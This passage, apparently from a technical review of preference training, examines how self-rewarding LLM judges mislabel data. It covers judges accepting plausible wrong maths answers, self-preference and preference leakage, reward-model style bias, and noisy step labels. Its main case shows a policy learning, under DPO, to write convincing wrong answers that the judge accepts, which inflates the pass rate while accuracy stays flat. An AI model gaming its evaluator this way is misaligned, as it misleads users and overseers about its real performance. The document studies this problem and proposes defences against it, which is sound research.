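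The useful quantity for a developer is $(1-a)f$ before training, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. It was 0.51 for Qwen-3-4B. Zhou reports that the higher this share is in a setting, the further the pass rate later departs from accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's judge accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and the effect was weaker. Developers can estimate the share from a modest set of problems with known answers, without a training run.

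### Why a judge accepts wrong answers

A judge without an answer key has to solve the problem to know whether an answer is correct. Recognizing that an answer looks correct takes much less work. The instructions in this experiment told the judge to solve the problem independently, but they also limited it to 256 tokens and asked for only a short record, with the score first and the explanation last. A model that fills in the record in that order gives its score before it writes any working.

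If the verdict measures plausibility, DPO will train the policy to be plausible. A rising pass rate could also mean that the judge had become more lenient, so Zhou had the original, untrained judge score wrong answers from before and after training. On the 128-problem subset, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the answers had become more convincing. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter, with a clean layout and faulty arithmetic, so a length penalty like DICE's would not have caught them.

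A control run kept the data and the algorithm the same but labelled responses by comparing them with the correct answers instead of using the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. With the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not rise, so the inflated pass rate came from the judge's labels rather than from DPO itself.

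### What the pairs contained

The acceptance rates allow a rough estimate of what the first training pairs looked like. Suppose the chosen response is a random draw from the accepted answers and the rejected response a random draw from the rejected ones. (Real answers to the same problem are more alike than this.)

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 70% |
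| correct | wrong | 27% |
| wrong | correct | 2% |
| correct | correct | 1% |

When exactly one answer in a pair is correct, the label is right about 94% of the time. A test on such pairs would have made this judge look excellent.

The harm probably came from the 70% of pairs in which both answers are wrong. Neither ranking is right for these pairs, so an unbiased labeller would choose at random and the effects on the policy would largely cancel. A judge that goes by plausibility consistently picks the more convincing answer, so the effects add up. This is in effect a systematic labelling error, but an accuracy figure that leaves out ties does not count it. The correctly labelled 27% could in principle have raised accuracy, but without reasoning the policy had little ability to improve, since even perfect labels raised its accuracy by only 3 points.

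A preference for plausible answers does not always lead to the same result. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a model from a different developer, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 with no significant change in accuracy. The other two showed no such inflation. In the inflated runs, the answers became longer, and the share that hit the token limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter, so a developer who watches for only one sign may miss the problem in another model.

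### Errors that other judges share

A natural response is to ask a different model. Zhou had several judges score Qwen-3-4B's answers without any further training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen-3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

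These figures come from the run with the mildest result for the three-family ensemble. Averaged over three runs, the ensemble accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. The difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 31 percentage points to 9, which made it almost useless for telling them apart.

If the three judges had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after. The actual rates were higher, by a wider margin before training, so the judges already shared many errors that self-play did not create. Self-play also added shared errors, as the three judges unanimously accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before. For 117 of these, none had accepted the policy's earlier answer. After training, the other two judges accepted 97% of the wrong answers that Llama, the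 strictest judge, accepted, so adding them to Llama removed hardly any errors.

Zhou also labelled the training pairs by the ensemble's unanimous verdict. The share of wrong answers that the ensemble accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. For Qwen-3-14B, which had no part in the training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. The policy seems to have learned something that convinces language models in general, rather than the quirks of the three judges.

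The paper offers a model of why voting fails. In this model, all judges respond to the same kind of plausibility, and each is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is. Any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, such as majority or unanimity, will then accept more wrong answers as plausibility rises. The proof is sound but depends on this shared signal, and a judge that runs a program or redoes the arithmetic responds to a different one.

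### Having the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and to reject the candidate answer when uncertain helped little, as it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the candidate as accepted only if the two matched. With the candidate still in view, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. Hiding the candidate gave about the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

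The reason is simple. A judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so

$$f \le 1-s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou puts $s$ at 0.93, which caps false acceptances at 7%. The 72% under the recompute instruction is far above this cap, which shows that the judge's supposedly independent solution leaned on the candidate.

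When the hidden-candidate judge supplied the training labels, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. These better labels prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics again stayed flat.

The test conditions favoured this remedy. The judge that answered first was right 97% of the time, while the same model as policy solved only about 30% of the same problems. The judge must have had more room to reason than the policy, so the experiment partly shows a strong solver checking a weak one. In ordinary self-rewarding training, the two would have the same abilities. The policy's wrong answers would then concentrate on problems that the judge also gets wrong, and $s$ could be far below the judge's overall accuracy. If $s$ were 0.2, the cap would be 80%. Zhou notes that the result assumes largely independent errors.

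Qwen-3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and then, as a weak judge, selected one to keep. Compared with keeping a random program, this raised the share that passed the real tests only from 27% to 29%, while the judge's overestimate grew from 20 points to 59. Selecting by a flawed score concentrated its errors even without training, and the same can happen in any method that takes the top-scoring sample as the chosen response. Making this judge commit to a solution first increased the overestimate to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The same step reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 points to 23.

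The method also needs final answers that a program can compare. Most preference data on open-ended requests lacks such answers, and Zhou leaves extending the method to these requests for future work.

### What the theoretical guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They prove that repeated self-rewarding makes a policy stable and that the influence of a poor starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. In their setting, the policy scores a response by its own log-probability:

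$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

The policy samples two responses to each prompt and trains until the difference in their implicit rewards matches the difference in these scores. A response therefore counts as better the more likely the policy already was to write it.

The proof follows one number from round to round. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the response that the policy in round $t$ finds most likely. Then

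$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the policy gives its favourite response a probability of 50% on every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 2, and if it gives 1%, $\kappa_t$ is 100. Fu and colleagues show that the bound on this number in one round grows only with the square root of its value in the round before, apart from smaller terms. A high value therefore shrinks towards a fixed level $U$:

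$$\kappa_T \le U + q^T(\kappa_0 - U), \qquad q \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs per round, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives its favourite response on any prompt in any round. If $nc$ is 81, $q$ is about 0.1, and each round removes nine tenths of the remaining excess. This is the contraction argument. It leads to the guarantee for the policy after $T$ rounds:

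$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{S + K_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad K_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\, q^{(T-1)/2}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own favourite response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. On the right, $S$ is constant, while $K_T$ measures the influence of the starting model and decays from round to round. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, and $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

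No correct answer appears anywhere in this result. What the theorem proves to improve is the policy's confidence in its own favourite. With an ideal update, each round raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a policy gives three answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.17 after one round and 0.01 after two, while that of the first answer rises to 0.99. This outcome still satisfies the guarantee. If the first answer had been correct, the same two rounds would have raised accuracy on that prompt from 50% to 99%. Self-rewarding of this kind can thus bring the accuracy of sampled answers close to that of the policy's most probable answers, which may be a real gain, but the ideal update never changes which answer is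 most probable.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They also cite experiments in which log-probability outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks, so confidence may track correctness there. But elsewhere they call the result a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. This does not follow, because a policy that answers 20% of problems correctly, like Zhou's, could satisfy the guarantee completely.

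The result also requires the ideal update to lie within the class of models that training can reach, and $\beta$ to be small, on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Both $c$ and $\gamma$ must stay above zero in every round, so the proof that confidence grows assumes a minimum level of confidence throughout.

The exponential decay also improves the bound only modestly. Since $c$ covers the starting model too, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The decaying term therefore never exceeds the constant one, and the rounds after the first can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model continues to weaken the guarantee through $c$, severely so for long responses. If a policy gives each of 100 tokens in its most likely response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs per round, the constant term divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is then 1.9, even before the division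 by $\gamma\delta$. A bound above 1 on a share of prompts carries no information, though the hidden constants make this only a rough check.

### Self-reward fidelity and shared parameters

Measuring whether the labels improve takes a standard from outside the model. Self-reward fidelity, which Zhu and colleagues used in the safety experiments described earlier, provides one. Its general form also covers graded scores:

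$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the outside verdict and $r_\theta$ is the policy's own verdict, both between 0 and 1. The responses come from the current policy, so fidelity is measured on the answers the judge has to label. For yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of responses on which the two verdicts match. Zhou's acceptance rates imply that Qwen-3-4B's fidelity fell from about 48% to 27%.

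Zhu and colleagues corrupted some of Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts on safety and, separately, corrected some of the wrong ones. With the corrections, the final share of safe responses reached 95.6%, compared with 92.2% for unaltered self-labelling. When only 17% of the initial verdicts were correct, it ended at 11.6%. The share of correct verdicts below which training becomes harmful differs between models and tasks, so a developer cannot apply a threshold from one setting to another. The researchers also found that manipulating only the training prompts can make self-rewarding collapse.

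Fidelity can be high even when a judge cannot tell safe responses from unsafe ones, because a judge that calls every response safe has a fidelity equal to the share of safe responses. For Llama-3.1-8B that share was 89.9% at the start, so such a judge would have scored higher than the real one, which scored 84.8%. After three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, it would still have scored slightly higher (92.2% against 91.1%). The real judge's fidelity may have risen partly because it accepted more responses, and not because it had learned to distinguish them better. Llama-3.2-3B, whose training collapsed, ended with 45.4% safe responses and a fidelity of 44.4%, which is close to what a judge that accepts everything would produce. The difference between the acceptance rates for good and bad responses, which Zhou reports, would show whether the judge had learned to distinguish them better, since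 it is zero for a judge that accepts everything.

Zhu and colleagues trace the link between answering and judging to the parameters that the two share. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss for answering and $g_J$ the gradient of the loss for judging. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the answers changes the judging loss by about

$$-\eta\, \langle g_J, g_A\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the answers also improves the judge. In the researchers' measurements, they generally did when the labels came from the outside evaluator. Wrong labels can make the answering gradient oppose the judging one, so that the same step makes the judge worse. This argument holds for one small step on a fixed batch, and Zhu and colleagues leave a proof for many rounds to future work. The mechanism does fit their control experiment, in which freezing the judge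 prevented nearly all of the later damage at moderate error rates.

Freezing the judge would not have solved the problem in the mathematics audit, where the original judge accepted more and more of the trained policy's errors. On the safety task, however, the frozen judge's fidelity held steady. A frozen judge cannot get worse through training, but the policy can still learn which answers it accepts. The risk is probably greatest when most answers are wrong and the judge accepts most of them from the start, as with Qwen-3-4B on GSM8K.

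## Judges that favour text like their own

The judges in the mathematics audit accepted wrong answers that looked plausible. A judge may also favour a response because it wrote that response or would have written a similar one. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses higher than their quality warrants.

A judge that prefers its own answer may simply be right, since strong models often do write the better answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two cases by treating a judge's score as the sum of the response's quality $Q$ and the judge's bias $b$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

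$$\sigma\big([Q(y_1)-Q(y_2)] + [b(y_1)-b(y_2)]\big)$$

They estimate the quality part from a reference vote by three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The vote matched human annotators on 74 of 100 prompts. Self-preference is the win rate the judge gives its own responses minus the win rate those responses get in the reference vote.

Comparing a judge's preferences with the reference can reverse a conclusion about whether the judge favours its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of comparisons, while the reference preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers. Without the reference, Qwen would look slightly biased towards itself, because the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same comparisons.

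The method can overstate self-preference in weak judges. The measured self-preference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and only 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version, both compared with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A judge that guesses at random gives its own answers half of the wins. If the reference judge gives those answers 8% of the wins, the measured self-preference is 42 points, even though the guessing judge has no preference. Measured self-preference may therefore be lower in larger models mostly because they judge better.

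### Comparing responses of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by testing judges on responses of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The models whose sizes are public range from 3 to 671 billion parameters.

1. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The average was the answer's quality score.
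2. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25.
3. Each of the 20 models compared its own answer with every equal answer, once in each order. The comparison counted as a win for its own answer only if the model chose it both times.
4. The same model compared pairs of other models' answers that were equal to each other and to its own. The baseline is how often it chose a designated answer both times.
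5. Self-preference is the rate in step 3 minus the baseline.

A separate test checked whether the models could judge at all. Each had to pick the better answer in 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Only 13 of the 20 models reached 80%. These are seven of the 13:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference (points) | Accuracy on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
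| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Of the 13 competent judges, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. The extremes are well outside sampling error. For example, the 95% confidence interval for LongCat-Flash-Chat was 25.9 to 35.0 points. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its accuracy as a judge predicted how neutral it was. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 with the same accuracy differed by 20 points in bias, so a developer cannot assume that a new version of a judge has the same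 bias as the old one.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline is defined to count each pair of other models' answers twice, designating each answer once. A consistent verdict therefore counts once as a hit and once as a miss, so the baseline equals half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge prefers. Subtracting it corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order of the answers. But a judge that prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers will still show a positive self-preference, even if it favours other models' bullet points just as much.

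The quality scores are also rough. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, more than twice the threshold for equality. When human experts sorted 1,000 deliberately difficult answers into groups of equal quality, their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. Random scoring errors would mostly cancel out over the thousand or more comparisons per judge, but a bias shared by both scoring models would remain. For example, if both models overrate Claude's answers, Claude will seem to underrate its own answers even when it judges them correctly.

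The researchers reduced the bias by asking four strongly self-preferring judges to choose the better answer separately on each of the five qualities, then taking each judge's majority choice. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, where it fell by 69.9%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

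### What a range of −38% to +90% means

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to correct judges without human labels, reports a wider range. Ten models answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests, and each model judged all the answers in pairs. The researchers used each judge's verdicts to compute Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They compared the rating a judge gave its own answers with the average rating those answers got from the other judges. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of 100 prompts, the range was −21% to +56%.

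These percentages are differences in Elo ratings, so a judge that rates itself 90% higher does not mislabel 90% of pairs, or even 90% more pairs than another judge. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so the same gap of 100 points is 10% of a rating of 1,000 and 25% of a rating of 400. The other judges may also be wrong about the answers. GLM-4-Flash seems to be an unusual judge in general, since its ratings of all ten models on the second set had a correlation of only 0.19 with the average of the judges. The range is good evidence that judges differ in the direction of their bias, as Yang and colleagues also found, but it is little help in estimating how many labels a given judge would get wrong.

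### Recognition and familiarity

One proposed cause is that judges recognize their own text. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can identify their own responses and tend to prefer them. Another is familiarity, which researchers usually measure by perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token (word or part of a word) at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the tokens is one quarter. A model's own responses usually have low perplexity under that model, because it generates them by picking tokens to which it gives high probability.

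Recognition and familiarity both predict that a judge will prefer its own answer to someone else's. Only familiarity predicts that it will also favour predictable text written by someone else, and that it will prefer the more typical of two responses it wrote itself.

Experiments on style fit the familiarity explanation well. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same "attractive" style before the judge evaluated them. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. However, rewriting would also make a judge's own text harder to recognize, so the result does not rule out recognition as the cause.

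Zhang and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Their method trains a small neural network to adjust each verdict so that the judges' ratings move closer to their average. The network's inputs include how similar each answer is to the one the judge itself wrote. With these inputs, the average correlation between the judges' ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Without them, the judges agreed with each other even more closely, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51. Similarity to the judge's own answer therefore seems to carry real information about its errors. (The similarity measure covers meaning as well as style, so it is not a test of perplexity.)

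### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a student model whose training data came from the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this bias preference leakage. The judge and the data generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family.

The researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B, each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. For each pair of students, their two teachers then judged whose answers were better. The leakage score is how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means each teacher gives its own student about 62% of the wins.

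The students of GPT-4o and Gemini had that score, averaged over two benchmarks. With judges further removed from the data generators, it fell:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| same model | 23.6% |
| generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| same family, same series | 8.9% |
| same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage does not appear in every pairing of models. The score was −0.1% for the students of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, and 1.7% in a repeat with Qwen-2.5-14B as the student. Both pairings with Gemini had high scores. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 may be too similar in style for either to favour its own student over the other's.

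When asked whether a response came from their student, the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Yet a small trained classifier told the three students' responses apart with 82.4% accuracy, when guessing would give 33%. The students' text therefore has a recognizable style, which can sway a judge that cannot identify its source. This counts against deliberate recognition as the cause, at least for leakage. Rewriting the responses to remove their style or their formatting cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%, and changing only the wording cut it to 11.2%.

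In the experiment most relevant to preference training, the teachers only labelled pairs. Li and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B on human-written answers, then had each teacher label pairs of responses and trained the model on those labels with DPO. The leakage score averaged 5.2% across two benchmarks, much lower than the 23.6% from training on the teachers' own answers. The effect is small and somewhat uncertain, since the score was 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other, but it suggests that a policy can learn some of the labeller's preferences from labels alone. A developer who then evaluates the policy with the same judge will overestimate its progress.

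### Which biases cancel within a pair

The effect on self-generated pairs depends on what exactly the judge favours. What follows is reasoning from the Bradley-Terry model, not an experimental result. Suppose the judge's score has three parts:

$$S(y) = Q(y) + b\,o(y) + c\,f(y)$$

Here $o(y)$ is 1 if the judge's own model wrote the response and 0 otherwise, $b$ is a fixed bonus for its own text, $f(y)$ measures how typical the response is for that model, and $c$ is the strength of the liking for typical text. The label depends only on the difference between two scores:

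$$S(y_1)-S(y_2) = [Q(y_1)-Q(y_2)] + b\,[o(y_1)-o(y_2)] + c\,[f(y_1)-f(y_2)]$$

If the judge's own model wrote both responses, the middle term is zero, because the judge overrates both by the same amount. The label is then as accurate as it would be without the bonus. If another model wrote one of the responses, as in training on pairs from mixed sources, the full bonus affects the label. The judge's preference for typical text still matters in both cases, because even two samples from the same model are rarely equally typical.

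In this illustration, the better response is ahead by 0.5 and each bias is worth 1.0 when it applies:

| Pair | Bias | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| both from the judge's model | bonus for own text | 38% |
| both from the judge's model, the worse one more typical | liking for typical text | 62% |
| mixed sources, the judge's model wrote the worse one | bonus for own text | 62% |
| mixed sources, the judge's model wrote the better one | bonus for own text | 18% |

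A uniform bonus cancels out only when the judge compares two responses. In the GSM8K audit, the judge scored each answer separately, so such a bonus would raise the number of wrong answers accepted. On a short scale such as 0 to 5, a bonus can also push both responses to the top grade and hide a real difference between them.

A liking for typical text is the more serious problem for self-rewarding training because it can feed on itself. Let $f(y)$ be the log-probability of the whole response under the current policy, which is also the judge and the reference model. At the exact optimum of the DPO loss, the next policy is

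$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+c/\beta}\; e^{Q(y)/\beta}$$

The bonus $b$ no longer appears. The exponent is above 1, which makes probable responses more probable, as in the log-probability method from the previous section. That method corresponds to $c=1$ with no quality term. Suppose one response is 50 times as probable as another but worse by 0.3, with $c=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$. The judge's preference for typical text gives the worse response an advantage of 0.39, which outweighs the quality difference. After one round the worse response is 60 times as probable as the better one, so the bias in the next round's label is larger. An unbiased judge would have reduced the ratio from 50 to about 27.

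There is some direct evidence that such a bias produces wrong labels when the paired responses come from different models. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model trained on data from OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the related model's response was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other response. Other features of the responses, such as length, could explain part of this difference. A prompt-based correction did not reduce it (it was 18.3 points), but adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3 points.

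### Reward models and the styles of particular models

Reward models write no text, so they have no responses of their own to prefer, but they can still favour a style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. To measure how typical a response $y$ is of some model $m$, they take its log-probability under $m$ per byte of text, $s_m(y)$, and subtract the median for the other models in a panel of ten:

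$$\Delta s_m(y) = s_m(y) - \operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y)$$

The subtraction removes predictability that all the models share, so a high value means the response is more typical of $m$ than of the others. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between this value and the reward.

| Reward model | Average strength over ten styles | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style | Correlation with its own base model's style |
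|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | not in the panel |

All five reward models favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct most, including those built on Llama, which is hard to explain by a bias towards their own base model. Fein and colleagues suspect that the styles come from the preference data, in which text from these model families is common. The correlations are weak on average, and even the largest accounts for only about 14% of the variance in reward ranks. The researchers also did not hold quality constant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may write better answers than many of the other models, in which case part of the correlation reflects correct judgements of quality.

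They could remove some other biases. Their method takes the average internal activation of the reward model on examples with a feature, such as verbosity, and subtracts the average on examples without it. This gives a direction in the model's activations, which they delete before the model computes its reward. It worked for three biases, to different degrees:

- **Length.** AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. After the correction, the figures were 82% and 76%. Unlike the older DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers, the newer models had learned to penalize them.
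- **Uncertainty.** Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the change was less than 4 points for every model.
- **Position.** Reward models favoured answers at certain places in a list of options. The correction reduced this for some models but did not eliminate it.

Applying all three corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, because correcting for it also removed useful agreement with users who were right.

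Fein and colleagues also classify model style as resistant, but they report no attempt to remove it from the rewards, and their supporting evidence is mixed. A linear classifier could partly detect style in the reward models' activations, but its performance fell close to chance after the researchers deleted one direction, much as it did for length. A simple correction might therefore work better than the classification suggests.

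The style correlations also come from responses by many models to many prompts, and they may be smaller between two samples from one policy. In the paper, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length was 0.32 when responses to all prompts were pooled, and 0.10 among 64 responses by one model to the same prompt. If style behaves similarly, a reward model's preference for Qwen's style would cause fewer wrong labels in self-generated pairs than the table suggests.

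## Errors that come from the model generating the responses

The policy's behaviour can make a label wrong even when the labeller is unbiased and has a correct answer key, because it affects what the label measures and which responses are available to compare. Mathematical reasoning, where developers label the steps of a solution instead of pairs of responses, is a clear example.

### Step labels that depend on the policy

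A process reward model scores each step of a solution. To train one without paying people to check every step, developers often use Monte Carlo estimation. They cut a solution off after a given step, have the policy complete it several times, and compare the final answers with the known correct answer. In the "hard" version, that step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

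The label therefore records whether the policy can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is right. A wrong step can be labelled correct if the policy later corrects the mistake, and a right step can be labelled incorrect if the policy makes a mistake afterwards. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied both errors in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. In one of their examples, a solution treats 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37), and a reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100.

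Sampling more completions makes right steps fail less often, but it also lets more wrong steps pass. If the policy recovers from a particular wrong step in 10% of its completions, the step passes 57% of the time with eight completions and 97% of the time with 32. A more capable policy involves a similar trade-off, since it blunders less but also recovers from more mistakes. On steps that people had labelled, the hard Monte Carlo labels from seven policies were right between 61% and 67% of the time. The largest policy, with 32 billion parameters, produced slightly less accurate labels than the smallest, with 1.5 billion.

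To correct the labels, Xie and colleagues had a second language model check whether each completion that reached the right answer had a later step that explicitly revised the one being labelled. If it did, the completion no longer counted in favour of the labelled step. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the policy that produced their training labels, and from 61.0% to 68.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

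This correction can only change a step's label from pass to fail. It cannot fix the labels of correct steps that were marked as fails, and it will wrongly fail some correct steps that had passed. If F1 (which balances precision and recall) measures the detection of wrong steps, the paper's accuracy and F1 scores imply that the correction fixed about 7% of the training policy's labels and introduced errors in about 4%.

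The researchers dealt with the remaining errors during training. They trained a reward model on the corrected labels, used it to rescore every step, and replaced a label with the model's score wherever the two differed by more than a threshold. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions, the average score was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the correction and 57.4 after the repeated training, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. The repeated training probably removes scattered errors well, but an error regular enough for the reward model to learn would remain.

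The reward models also picked one of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With the original labels, they picked a correct solution 71.5% of the time, below the 72.7% from taking the policy's most likely solution. The full method reached 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote among the eight (75.8%). The labels are for steps, and the researchers did not train a policy on them, so the error rates don't carry over to preference pairs.

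### Pairs from one model and from several

The generating model can cause errors in preference pairs when the label depends on which model wrote each response. Developers sometimes skip the labeller and mark the stronger model's response as chosen. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this shortcut with other ways of building pairs for safety training.

The researchers used six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, and then with DPO on pairs of responses to 10,000 safety-related prompts. They then gave the trained models 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of responses that scored 5, the most harmful grade. The averages below are across all six models.

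| Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label | Average attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy | policy | reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| any of 11 models | any of 11 models | reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| original dataset | original dataset | people | 26% | 4–41% |
| any of 6 models | any of 6 models | reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o | policy | who wrote it | 54% | 30–66% |
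| larger open model | policy | who wrote it | 55% | 33–69% |
| human-preferred response from the dataset | policy | who wrote it | 57% | 31–69% |

Accuracy on general benchmarks barely differed between these methods, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

Most of the harm seems to come from labelling by source. Among the methods that use a reward model, mixing responses from several models raised the average from 14% to 22% or 28%, while all three methods that label by source ended above 50%. All six models did best with self-generated pairs, but for three of them the lead over the pool of 11 was only two or three points, which could be due to chance with 100 prompts. A cruder measure based on keywords reverses the order of these two methods, with averages of 54% for self-generated pairs and 36% for the pool, but labelling by source still did worst.

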